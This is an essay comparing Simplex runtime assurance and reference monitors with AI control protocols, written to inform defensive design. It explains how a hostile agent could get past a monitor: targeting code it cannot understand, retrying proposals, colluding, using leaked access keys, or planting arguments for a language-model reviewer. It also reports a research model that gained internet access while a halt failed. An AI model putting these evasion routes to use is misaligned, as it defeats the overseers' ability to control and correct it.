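A trusted model with no hidden aims can still miss a flaw in the billing software because it doesn't understand the code. Trust in this sense makes deliberate failures less likely but doesn't prevent honest mistakes. Verifying a Simplex monitor is meant to rule out both, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

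Keeping the monitor simple also limits its performance much less in Simplex than in AI control. The car's monitor only has to compare two distances, so engineers can keep it simple enough to verify without making it worse at its job. It doesn't need to be able to drive or have information about the car's destination. A model that reviews code has to understand the code. Using a weaker model makes it easier to trust, but it will generally understand less of the code and so review it less well.

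Shah and Flynn compare control to a driving instructor with dual controls, who trusts the student but is ready to brake. The comparison is partly misleading because an instructor drives better than the student, whereas Shah and colleagues expect AI monitors to usually be weaker than the models they oversee.

Without a proof, operators have to rely on tests. In a control evaluation, a red team, which plays the adversary, tries to get harmful behaviour past the safeguards. The result depends on the team's skill and on how much of the system it tests. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its red team had tested one key component of the monitoring system rather than the whole.

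### The case for control and the main doubt

The main argument for control is that operators can use it without first establishing that a model is aligned. Shah and colleagues say that reliable methods for measuring misalignment don't yet exist. For a weak model, a developer can argue that it couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried. That argument no longer works once a model is capable enough, but with control the developer can argue instead that the safeguards would stop the model if it tried. A red team can test that claim whatever the model's real aims are.

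Under a control protocol, the operator doesn't have to assume that the capable model has good aims, but does have to assume that the weaker model that monitors it won't help it. This is an improvement, because it is easier to believe that a model won't scheme if it lacks the ability. But the weaker model also has to be capable enough to notice harm, and Bengio and colleagues describe current safeguards as imperfect, especially against attacks designed to defeat them.

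Developers don't rely on control alone. Shah and Flynn describe alignment training as Google's primary defence and control as an additional layer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases part of its argument about sabotage on an assessment that its models have no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals.

The main doubt about control is that it may stop working as untrusted models become more capable. Shah and colleagues accept that oversight gets harder as the capability gap between a model and its overseer widens, and they expect control arguments to be insufficient for highly capable systems. A reviewer that can't follow a piece of code can't tell whether it is safe. It could reject everything it doesn't understand, but then the company would lose much of the benefit of using the more capable model.

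Simplex doesn't have this problem as long as its assumptions hold, because a cleverer controller can't get more acceleration out of the car's engine.

Shah and colleagues reply that AI capabilities should grow without very large jumps if computing power and research effort increase gradually. Developers could then test their safeguards on each new model and find weaknesses before the gap becomes too large. The safeguards would only need to work for the next few steps in capability. Monitors should improve too, because they can use the same advances in AI. Google's plan follows this approach by tying its safeguards to measured abilities, with four levels for a model's ability to evade detection and three for its ability to carry out an attack. Google's monitors currently rely on the model's visible reasoning, but Shah and Flynn expect that monitoring more capable models will require analysing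 their behaviour and possibly their inner workings.

This reply is more convincing about sudden surprises than about the gap itself. If operators trust only models too weak to scheme, their monitors can't improve beyond a certain point, while the untrusted models can. The gap would then still widen under gradual progress, though gradually. To use stronger monitors, operators would need another reason to trust them, such as good evidence about their aims or safeguards that make collusion difficult. Shah and colleagues agree that operators won't be able to rely on weakness to trust more powerful monitors, and they discuss safeguards against collusion.

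Gradual progress can also be fast. Shah and colleagues make no assumption about the time between one level of capability and the next, and they think AI research done by AI could shorten it drastically. Developers might then see that a safeguard was about to fail but not have time to replace it. Developers' risk estimates can also change within months. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

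## Random faults, design errors and deliberate attack

How much operators can learn from a control protocol's test results depends on why the untrusted component misbehaves. A worn-out part, a bug or a saboteur can each cause the same bad command, but last year's failure rate predicts failures from wear much better than it predicts sabotage.

### Four fault models

A fault model describes the ways in which a component might go wrong. The most familiar is random failure, in which wear, heat or radiation breaks a part. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call such faults natural because no human action causes them. Probability describes random failure well, since similar parts wear out in similar ways and nobody chooses when one will break. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US aviation regulator's guidance on airliner systems, therefore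 expresses it in numerical probabilities. The guidance also tells manufacturers to assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to show that the result would not be catastrophic.

A design error is a mistake in the requirements, the design or the code. Every copy of the product has it from the first day, and it causes a failure whenever the circumstances that trigger it arise. Engineers disagree about whether a probability can describe it. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that it usually can't. One of their examples is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had started running on 1 March 2016, it would have worked for 35,040 hours by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. They dispute the view of Ladkin and Littlewood, who accept that software always fails in the same circumstances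 but argue that engineers can treat the failures as random because nobody knows when those circumstances will arise.

A failure rate of that kind depends on the inputs as much as on the program. Daniels and Tudor point out that it applies only while the pattern of use matches the pattern during testing. An attacker who can choose the inputs can therefore make the rate irrelevant without changing the program.

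In the Byzantine fault model, a component may do anything, including giving different information to different parts of the system. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which imagines generals around a besieged city trying to agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors. Suppose a commander orders two lieutenants to attack, and one lieutenant tells the other that the order was to retreat. The second lieutenant can't tell whether his colleague is lying or the commander sent two different orders. With ordinary messages, a solution exists only if more than two thirds of the generals are loyal, but with signatures that nobody can forge, one exists for any number of traitors. Engineers might estimate how often components turn Byzantine, but the proofs of both results have to cover everything such a component could do, without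 assigning probabilities to its actions.

A strategic adversary chooses its behaviour for the effect it will have, using whatever it knows about the defences. The taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues includes malicious faults, such as a logic bomb that a programmer hides in a product, and defines them by the harmful aims of the people responsible. A model that acquired hostile aims by accident during training doesn't fit this definition well, because it behaves like an attacker even though its developers meant no harm. Its past record is poor evidence of how it will behave, since it could behave well until the defences are weak. A probability can still describe things outside the model's control, such as sensor noise it can't predict.

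A proof that covers Byzantine behaviour also covers a strategic adversary. The difference between the two matters most when the evidence is an average.

### Weaknesses that components share

The fault model also determines how much a backup helps. If two parts fail independently, each on one flight in 10,000, both will fail on the same flight on one flight in 100 million. The FAA treats several failures as a single one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent.

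Design errors often aren't independent. Daniels and Tudor describe a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independent programmers wrote versions of the same program. Each version was extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than expected if their failures were independent. Hatton later calculated from the same data that a majority vote among three versions was still five to nine times as reliable as a single version.

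Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint*, class Simplex among the designs for random failures and warn that an intelligent attacker could exploit the same vulnerability in every component. Niu, Al Maruf and colleagues (2022) make the same criticism in a companion paper, *An Analytical Framework for Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems with Safety Guarantee*. It is a good criticism of the computers that run a Simplex system, because an intruder who takes over the main controller might reach the monitor and the fallback by the same route. The switching rule is not open to this criticism, since it allows for any permitted command.

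BFT++, an alternative that both papers analyse, runs several controllers with deliberately varied software, so that an attack crashes at least one of them. The crash triggers a restoration from a protected backup. In the worst case that Al Maruf and colleagues report, the crash takes two control cycles and the restoration another two, so the plant stays safe if it can withstand four cycles of disruption. This works because the attacker is an intruder and the original software is clean. It would not correct a misaligned model, because the backup would be misaligned too.

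### What an average miss rate hides

Suppose the company with the billing software tests its monitor on 1,000 harmful code changes. The monitor understands 900 of them and misses 9, or 1%. It doesn't understand the other 100 and misses 41. In total it misses 50, so the company records a miss rate of 5%.

If the agent's harmful changes are accidental and resemble those in the test set, about 5% will get through. If a design error makes the agent repeat one type of mistake, 1% or 41% could get through, depending on the type. A deliberately harmful agent with information about which code the monitor can't interpret would make all its harmful changes there, and 41% would get through.

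Even the 41% figure applies only if the agent knows no more than the general area of weakness. If the monitor always gives the same answer to the same change, the 41 changes it missed will get through every time, and an agent that could identify one of them in advance would be certain to succeed.

The average can also mislead a company trying to improve its monitor. Eliminating all nine misses among the changes the monitor understands would cut the recorded miss rate from 5% to 4.1%, but the hostile agent would still get 41% of its changes through.

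### Why retries defeat a good test

A component that can keep trying may get an unsafe action approved without knowing where the monitor is weak. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an abstract example, recast here as a chemical plant. The plant has 50 valves, all dangerous to open because the pressure behind them is too high. Each valve has its own noisy gauge, and the monitor, relying on that gauge, wrongly approves opening the valve 5% of the time. A planner asks to open one valve after another until the monitor approves a request.

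If the gauges' errors are independent, the chance of a wrong approval within k tries is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50. The same risk arises with ordinary, non-hostile planners, many of which generate several options and use one that passes the check.

The result depends on how the errors are related. If the gauges were always wrong together, 50 tries would be no more dangerous than one. At the other extreme, if no two gauges were ever wrong at the same time, the chances would add up, reaching 50% after 10 tries and 100% after 20.

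An operator could respond by limiting the number of tries and making each test stricter. To keep the chance of any error over 10 tries to at most 5%, whether or not the errors are independent, each test needs an error rate of at most 0.5%, and that rate has to hold for every proposal the component might make. The billing monitor has an error rate of 41% in its weak area, so an agent with five independent tries there would succeed about 93% of the time.

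### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the component

Wan and colleagues propose that the monitor compute a set of permitted actions instead of testing proposals one by one. The system carries out a proposal if it is in the set and otherwise switches to the fallback. For the car approaching a wall, at 20 m/s and 27.4 m away with checks every 0.1 s, the set contains every command from full braking to an acceleration of about 1.5 m/s². This range does not depend on how many proposals the driver makes.

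They call an action viable if it keeps the system in the recoverable set, and they call whatever produces the proposals a generator. Their first result is that, for a single decision, the highest probability with which any possible generator could get a nonviable action carried out equals the probability that the permitted set contains at least one such action.

The system carries out only proposals in the permitted set, so a nonviable action can get through only when the set contains one. The probability that it does is therefore an upper bound on any generator's chance of getting a nonviable action through. To show that some generator can reach this bound, Wan and colleagues imagine one that has access to the plant's true state and the permitted set, and proposes a nonviable action whenever the set contains one.

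Suppose the car's monitor wrongly extends the range to 2 m/s² on 1% of checks. This error would never affect a cautious driver who never asks for more than 1 m/s². A hostile driver who could recognise those checks would ask for 2 m/s² on all of them. The theorem gives the figure for the hostile driver, 1%, which is the figure a designer needs if the driver could be anyone.

The second result covers a whole run. If the generator has no way around the monitor and engineers have certified the fallback, the probability that the system ever violates its safety requirement is at most

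Γ + Σεₜ + η.

Here Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the monitor's range of possible states. The term εₜ is the probability that, at check t, the monitor permits an action that is unviable in at least one of those states. The last term, η, is the probability that the engineers' advance certification doesn't hold. The formula has no term for the generator, so the bound would be the same even if somebody replaced the generator with a hostile one halfway through the run.

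The ε terms can add up quickly. A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 864,000 checks a day, so even a one-in-a-million chance of error per check would add 86 percentage points to the bound. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed calculation, such as the car's distance formula, which engineers can verify once in advance. Every ε is then zero, and the only remaining statistical risk in operation comes from estimating the state. Their separate theorem on partial observation covers the limits of that estimate.

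Classic Simplex is a special case in which the monitor knows the state exactly and uses a fixed rule, so only η remains. Black-Box Simplex checks one plan at a time, but retries don't weaken it if its simulation is accurate, because it will reject a dangerous plan as reliably after many attempts as on the first.

### What the guarantee requires

The no-bypass condition is strict. If a hostile generator has a 1% chance of reaching the motors directly, the system has at least a 1% chance of carrying out a nonviable action, however good the monitor is. Closing every direct route is a separate engineering problem. The fallback's certificate must also hold regardless of what the generator did before the handover.

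The probabilities in the formula must also hold for every generator. A team might run its usual controller for a month and find that the state estimate was wrong once in a thousand checks. That wouldn't establish the error rate for a hostile controller, which could steer the plant to wherever the sensors work worst. Wan and colleagues make this point about methods that calibrate their estimates on one normal system. If the team applied its measured rate to a hostile controller, it would make the same mistake as the company that relied on its monitor's 5% average.

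It is easy to make a similar mistake when combining measurements. If thirteen measurements each have a range that contains the true value 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all thirteen ranges will contain the true values only 51% of the time.

The monitor can use the generator's suggestions to narrow the permitted set, because removing actions can't make the set less safe. It must not skip a check because the generator reports high confidence, since a hostile generator would always report high confidence. The same applies to control monitors that read an agent's reasoning. A monitor can safely treat suspicious reasoning as an extra reason to block an action. But if it also allows suspicious actions when the agent explains them well, the agent has an incentive to write convincing explanations.

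Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem gives an exact figure only for nonviable actions. For actual harm it gives an upper limit, because an action that lacks a safety certificate can still turn out well. The theorem also covers only a single monitor on a single channel. Wan and colleagues say that a system with several would need new risk calculations, and an office agent with separate checks on its email, code and payments is such a system.

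For a language model agent, the hardest requirement to meet is the permitted set. If a trusted model reviews code, the permitted set is effectively every change the reviewer would approve. With so many possible changes, at least one harmful change would almost certainly pass, so the worst-case probability of a harmful change passing, over all agents, is close to 100%. A real agent may do much less damage, because it might not find such a change, or the company might catch it searching for one. But the company's safety argument then has to rely on what the agent knows and how many attempts it gets, neither of which matters in a Simplex proof.

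### A hostile driver

Suppose the driver of the car wants to cause harm, but every condition for the braking monitor holds: the brakes and sensors work, and the driver can't disconnect anything. The monitor will always stop the car short of the wall, however often or cleverly he accelerates at it.

A hostile driver can also take his passenger to the wrong town. If the failure set includes only hitting a wall, the monitor won't stop him from running over a pedestrian. He can also trigger the brakes so often that the car never arrives. Wan and colleagues count frequent use of the fallback as a loss of performance rather than safety, which is reasonable for a delivery robot but less reasonable for an ambulance, where delay can harm the patient.

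People have carried out deliberate attacks using systems with automatic limits like these. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner, alone in the cockpit, deliberately flew it into a mountainside and killed all 150 people aboard. According to *Accident to the Airbus A320-211 registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings*, the final report by the French air accident investigators (BEA), he used the autopilot to begin a descent towards 100 feet. The report notes that the crew could not select a speed above the aircraft's maximum operating speed. That limit protected the airframe from excessive speed but did not prevent a descent into terrain. A terrain warning sounded for the last 25 seconds, but the warning system could not take control of the aircraft.

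In December 2016, an attacker drove a hijacked truck into a Berlin Christmas market. DW's *Automatic brakes stopped Berlin truck* (2016) reports that an investigation by German news organisations found the truck stopped after 70 to 80 metres because its automatic brake had sensed a collision. The brake may have saved many lives, but the attack still killed 12 people. The European Union had required such brakes to reduce rear-end collisions between vehicles. DW's *Trucks as weapons* (2016) explains that a driver can usually overrule the brake by pressing the accelerator, because the sensors might mistake a parked car for an obstacle. Once the sensors register a collision, the brake overrules the driver. Deferring to the driver until then makes sense if the driver is trying to avoid a crash.

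Engineers could add hitting a pedestrian to the failure set, or crossing a boundary on the map. Each addition needs sensors that can recognise the danger and a new calculation of the states from which the fallback can still prevent it. Driving to the wrong destination is harder to add, because it depends on where the passenger wants to go. A map boundary could keep the car inside the city but wouldn't ensure that it reached the right address. A daily limit on an agent's bank transfers has the same weakness, since the agent could send the full permitted amount to a thief every day.

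## Keeping the untrusted component away from every other channel

The braking monitor stops a hostile driver only if every route to the engine and brakes runs through it. If he can reach the engine directly, switch the monitor off or feed it a false speed, he can evade the check. Computer security researchers faced this problem two decades before Simplex, when organisations began to share one computer among users who might attack it.

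### The reference monitor

In 1972 James Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to use the same machine. The study describes a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program. It has to meet three requirements:

- Programs can't reach anything except through it, a property that engineers now call complete mediation.
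- Programs can't alter it or switch it off.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Each requirement is of little use without the others. A program can bypass a verified monitor that doesn't cover every route, and a program that can rewrite the monitor can replace the verified version with an unverified one.

A Simplex proof takes all three for granted, and early Simplex systems did little to enforce them. According to Mohan and colleagues, the untrusted controller, the monitor and the fallback were all application software, so the guarantee also depended on the operating system. Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues point out in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) that an operating system fault that crashed the monitor or the fallback would leave the plant unprotected. Their design adds a hardware timer that restarts the whole computer if a safety-critical task doesn't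 finish on time. This works for accidental faults, which they assume can stop the fallback but can't change its logic, its output or the sensor readings. An intruder who controlled the operating system might be able to change all of them.

### A monitor on separate hardware

S3A, the secure version of Simplex by Mohan and colleagues, assumes that the attacker already has full administrator rights on the main controller's computer. The monitor and the fallback controller run on a separate chip between that computer and the plant. The sensors and the motor connect to the chip, so the computer gets sensor readings through the chip and can't move the motor unless the chip passes on its command.

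The prototype balanced an inverted pendulum, with the main controller running 50 times a second on an ordinary Linux computer. The chip checked the angle of the rod and the position of the cart, as in classic Simplex, but it also timed the controller. One run of the control code normally took between 4.8 and 5.4 microseconds. The computer sent the chip a message at the start and end of each run, and the chip switched to the fallback if the interval was under 4.6 or over 5.7 microseconds. The chip also timed the computer's idle periods, so that malware couldn't wait for the controller to finish and then run undetected.

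Mohan and colleagues imitated malware by adding loops of arithmetic to the control code. Even the shortest loop pushed the timing out of range, and the chip could detect such a change within 5.7 microseconds. They then tested the check on the pendulum alone, using commands meant to topple it as quickly as possible. It detected the attack after five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds.

The safety guarantee doesn't depend on the faster timing check. Malware that reproduced the normal timing would still have to get past the check on the pendulum's physical state. Malware might manage to fake the timing, because the timing messages come from the computer under suspicion, and Mohan and colleagues accept that attackers could forge some measurements of this kind. Timing is also informative only because the control code does nearly the same calculation every time. An office agent might spend an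 hour on a program and a few seconds on an email, so it has no normal running time to compare against.

The operator still has to trust the chip, the sensors and the engineers with access to them. The failure set also has to include the right dangers. Stuxnet targeted motors that normally ran at 807 to 1,210 Hz and repeatedly changed their frequency to 1,410 Hz, then 2 Hz, then 1,604 Hz. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor with no rule about such changes would have allowed them.

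### Restarting before the plant is in danger

Other designs have trusted and untrusted software take turns on the same computer. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) allows for an adversary who takes full control of that computer after it starts. The cycle has four steps:

1. The computer restarts and loads clean software from read-only memory.
2. With its outside connections disabled, it runs the fallback and calculates how long the plant could withstand an adversary.
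3. It sets a separate hardware timer accordingly. The main software can't reach this timer.
4. The main controller takes over and the outside connections reopen. When the timer expires, it forces a restart, whether or not anyone has attacked.

*Securing Real-Time Internet-of-Things* (2017) illustrates the cycle with a drone. An attacker gains control and flies it towards a forbidden zone, but the timer forces a restart before it gets there.

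The car approaching a wall shows how to set the timer. Suppose a restart takes one second, and the adversary's last command keeps driving the engine until the restart finishes. The formula for the switching distance still applies, with T now meaning the whole time until trusted software is back in control. At 20 m/s and 200 m from the wall, T can be at most about 4.7 seconds, so the timer must expire within 3.7 seconds. At 50 m, T can be at most 0.85 seconds, which is less than the restart takes, so no setting is safe and the fallback has to stay in control. Once the fallback has stopped the car 25 m from the wall, it can set the timer for nearly 2.5 seconds and let the main controller drive again.

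Al Maruf and colleagues note that some of these designs calculate the timings while the plant is running and others in advance. The calculation allows for the worst case, in which an adversary controls the computer for the whole period between the trusted intervals, so it would also cover a main controller that was hostile from its first instruction. Restarting wouldn't fix such a controller, but trusted software would regain control in time to keep the car safe, as long as the start-up code, timer, sensors and model of the car were all sound.

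Frequent restarts interrupt the main controller, so some designs use several computers to reduce the interruption. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of resilience in computer-controlled physical systems, describes one such design, YOLO ("You Only Live Once"). It can restart each controller as often as every 100 milliseconds, and it rotates control among them so that at least one has always been restarted recently. The plant's inertia keeps it going during the brief gaps in control.

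### Competition for shared resources

An untrusted component can cause a crash without sending a dangerous command, by using up a resource that the fallback needs. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2018) describes a small drone built to resist these denial-of-service attacks. Its main controller runs in a container, where the operating system limits what a program can see and use. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker gets in through a software update and can run any program inside the container, but can't get out.

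The drone's computer was a Raspberry Pi with four processor cores, one of which Chen and colleagues reserved for the container. The main controller had no direct access to the sensors or the internet, and exchanged data with the trusted software over a single internal link. Despite these limits, the drone drifted and soon crashed in one test flight when the attacking program did nothing but read or write a large block of memory on its own core. The cores shared a connection to memory, and the program was taking up too much of it. When they limited the container's rate of memory access, the drone wobbled briefly under the same attack and then steadied.

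In another test the attacker flooded the internal link with messages. The drone flew in widening circles until its error in tilt or heading passed a set limit. The monitor then shut down the process that was receiving the messages and switched to the fallback, which steadied the drone. When the attacker shut down the main controller in flight, the monitor switched to the fallback after a set time without a command, and the drone recovered.

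The container added almost no load, whereas a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer, made every core noticeably busier. But the protection depends on Docker, the container software, and on the host operating system. Chen and colleagues recommend a verified host system but used ordinary Linux, because no existing autopilot hardware worked with a verified one. They also did not consider attacks that escape the container, though a capable adversary would have good reason to attempt one. Finally, they chose the limit on the drone's error without proving that the fallback could always recover from an error of that size.

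### False readings and intercepted commands

An isolated monitor can still receive false information. Bulusu sorts faults and attacks by where they come from, which part of the system they affect and what they change. On this scheme, Simplex mainly protects the controller and its firmware, the software built into the hardware. Bulusu concludes that Simplex covers only a narrow part of the problem because it does not address falsified sensor readings or timing faults. This slightly understates how newer designs handle timing faults, since both S3A and Chen and colleagues' drone switch to the fallback when an expected message is late. However, neither can detect when its sensors are being fed false signals.

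An attacker can falsify a sensor's readings without breaking into any computer. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites fake GPS signals that could steer a yacht off course. Attackers can also block or replace commands on their way to the motors. A monitor that has approved a safe command can't prevent this, so complete mediation must also cover the connection between the monitor and the motors.

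Bulusu recounts that Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them to the operators while it changed the motor speeds. Any monitor that used the same display data would have missed the change too. Bulusu argues that only a monitor with its own physical measurements of the motors could have detected it. S3A's chip reads its sensors directly, so malware on the main computer can't alter those readings.

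### The channels open to a language model agent

The car's controller needs only one output, a number for the engine or brakes, but a coding agent needs to read files, write files and run programs. Each of these actions can have effects well beyond the command a monitor checked.

An agent that obtains a password or access key may be able to use a service directly, without going through the tool that its operator monitors. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes how the company limits its coding agent, Codex, on a user's computer. By default, the agent's commands can change files only in the project folder and can't use the network. They can read most other files that the user can, because programming tools depend on them, and some of those files may contain access keys. Blocking the network makes this less dangerous, since a command can't directly send out what it has read. But it also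 prevents the agent from downloading software it needs, and a user who allows network access for that purpose weakens the protection.

Changes to shared files can have effects later. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions are still possible inside the sandbox, because a program outside it may later use a file that the agent has changed. Files also make a clean restart harder. Restarting the agent clears the text it was working from but leaves its files, which the new session may read. The operator would have to restore the files as well, and couldn't recall any email the agent had already sent.

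If the monitor is a language model, it has a further weakness, because the agent's code, comments and messages can contain arguments or instructions that might influence its verdict. A Simplex monitor doesn't have this weakness, since a speed reading can be false but can't contain an argument or an instruction. The agent could therefore interfere with a language-model monitor without altering its software. Moving the monitor to separate hardware wouldn't help, because it has to read the work to review it. Operators can narrow this channel for some tasks. For instance, software that enforces a daily transfer limit can ignore the agent's explanation, although a code reviewer still has to read the code.

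A language model is also far too large to meet Anderson's third requirement. But short, conventional software can hold back a tool call until the monitor approves it. Engineers could verify that no call gets through without approval, even though they couldn't verify that the approvals were correct.

### OpenAI's pause and its new containment

Events at OpenAI in September 2026 showed how much a control protocol can depend on isolation. On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited access to the internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company as saying that its safety case (its term for an assurance case) had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

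According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitoring detected the behaviour and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, which caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped. It continued for about two and a half hours until someone shut it down by hand. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour.

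The pause lasted until 1 October and was the second in three months. In August, OpenAI had described a two-week pause in some training of its latest models while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. The September failure came soon after this effort to prevent such failures, which is a reason to be cautious about any claim that an AI system cannot bypass its monitor.

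OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarises them in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, as Campbell (2026) had reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The models are kept inside several layers of isolation, including sandboxes with restricted permissions, virtual machines, and network and cloud boundaries. OpenAI says sandboxes alone are not enough to contain highly capable models.

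The company also introduced Control Room, a central service that can halt any research job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job has an identification number, and before producing more output, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. If a monitoring system orders a halt, Control Room refuses the job's later requests. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request.

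This design comes close to a reference monitor for the model's output. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models, so a job can't avoid a halt by ignoring an instruction to stop. It chose that software because it has fewer and more uniform paths than the researchers' own code, which is scattered and changes often. Complete mediation still requires that no model run outside the system, and The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, says the company constantly checks for models that do.

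A halt takes effect within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving the instruction. The delay occurs because the software stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. Thirty-five seconds is a great improvement on two and a half hours, but it doesn't include any time a monitor or a person spends deciding whether to order the halt.

Channels are easiest to close during training, because a model can often practise on stored copies of what it needs. IT之家 reports that once OpenAI's staff start using a model, they can give it wider access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring, because the model needs many of those channels to do its job.

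## Which policies a monitor can enforce by blocking or editing

Even if a monitor saw everything an agent did, could stop any of it and never made a mistake, some harms would still get past it because none of the agent's actions would clearly break the policy. Computer scientists have proved which policies such a monitor can enforce. These depend on whether it can only stop the program or can also hold back, replace and add actions.

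### Safety properties

A run is the sequence of actions that a program takes. A policy is a safety property if every violation shows in a finite prefix of the run (the actions up to some point) and no later action can undo it. "The car never hits the wall" is a safety property because a car that hits the wall does so at a definite moment. Staying out of any failure set is a safety property for the same reason.

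Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that watch a single run and halt the program when it is about to break the policy. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons:

- It sees one run, so the policy has to judge each run by itself, without reference to what the program might have done in other circumstances.
- It can't see the future. If the run so far is unacceptable, the monitor can't wait for a later action to make it acceptable, because the program might stop first.
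- It has to halt a bad run at some point, so a finite number of actions must be enough to show that the run is bad.

Schneider's example is a policy that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. A two-state machine, which Schneider calls a security automaton, can enforce it. The automaton starts in the state "no file read", in which the program may do anything. When the program reads a file, the automaton moves to the state "file read", in which the program may do anything except send. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor halts it.

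Agent developers can write similar policies today. *Tether* (2026) includes one that forbids an agent from uploading a copy of a sensitive file unless the agent has since rewritten the copy. The policy is precise if the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files. If the agent has a general command line instead, the monitor receives each action as a string of text, so the policy only approximates the intended rule. Schneider's automaton has the same weakness, because its definition of "send" has to cover every way the program could send a message.

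### Information flow and availability

An information flow policy limits what people can learn from a program's output. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that arranges meetings. The agent may tell other people when its user is free, but its offers must not depend on why the user is busy at other times. It could break this policy by offering slot 10 if a busy period is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 if it is a confidential interview. Either offer looks harmless because the user is free in both slots, but anyone who knows the pattern can tell from an offer of slot 11 that the user has a confidential interview.

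The leak is a difference between two runs, so neither run contains it. Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for policies about whole sets of runs. A limit on average response time over many runs is also a hyperproperty.

Availability policies fall outside this class for a different reason. Suppose a policy requires every user to get access to a printer eventually. However long a user has waited, the program could still grant access with its next action, so no finite prefix of an execution violates the policy.

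A deadline turns this policy into a safety property, but a monitor that can only halt the program may still be unable to enforce it. The monitor can enforce a limit of 100 program steps by halting the program before step 101, but it can't enforce a limit of 100 seconds this way, because time keeps passing while the user waits. Simplex has a fallback for a similar reason, because halting a car's controller doesn't stop the car.

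### What editing adds

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that can change a run without ending it in *Edit Automata* (2003). An edit automaton can suppress an action, so that it has no outside effect, and can insert actions that the program didn't take. It must be sound, meaning that its output always satisfies the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any run that already satisfied the policy.

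One of their examples is a market in which anyone who takes apples must pay for them. When a customer takes three apples, the automaton temporarily suppresses the action. If the customer next pays for three apples, the automaton releases both actions together. Otherwise, it issues a warning and cancels the sale. A monitor that could only halt the customer would have to either allow the first action and risk a theft, or halt even customers who would have paid.

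The automaton can enforce more policies mainly because it can hold actions back until they are known to be acceptable. For programs that always finish, holding actions back is enough to enforce any policy that applies to each run separately, provided that a computer can check the policy and that doing nothing is acceptable.

Policies are harder to enforce on programs that may run forever. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker show that edit automata can enforce renewal properties, under which an endless run is acceptable exactly when the run so far is acceptable at infinitely many points. Renewal properties include every safety property, and also the policy that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. An edit automaton can enforce the audit policy by holding back all the program's actions until the audit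 takes place. If the audit never takes place, none of those actions take effect.

A monitor still generally cannot enforce unbounded availability. A program might open a second file before closing the first, a third before closing the second, and so on. It eventually closes every file, but at least one is always open. An automaton that waited for every file to be closed at once would hold back the program's actions forever.

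Editing also has practical limits. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send it, or insert an action that requires a secret key it doesn't have. An edit automaton also still sees only one run, so it can't enforce information flow policies exactly.

### Rewriting by a trusted model

Control protocols also edit, but in a much looser sense. A trusted model that replaces an agent's billing repair with its own simpler one may discard a correct repair for a worse one, which violates the transparency requirement. Ligatti and colleagues call enforcement conservative when the monitor is sound but not necessarily transparent. A monitor can achieve this trivially by producing the same harmless output whatever the program does.

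The trusted model's rewriting would count as conservative enforcement only if its replacements were certain to satisfy the policy. The model's judgement doesn't guarantee this, whereas an edit automaton does by testing each run against a formal policy before releasing it.

Checking for transparency would also be difficult. Ligatti and colleagues let the designer define which sequences of actions are equivalent. For example, closing a file twice might count as closing it once. But no general method can decide whether two programs always behave the same way, so a company often couldn't confirm that a rewritten repair did everything the original did.

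The trusted model can, however, remove a problem that nobody has described formally, such as a misleading error message, whereas an edit automaton can enforce only the policy it is given.

### When an action cannot wait

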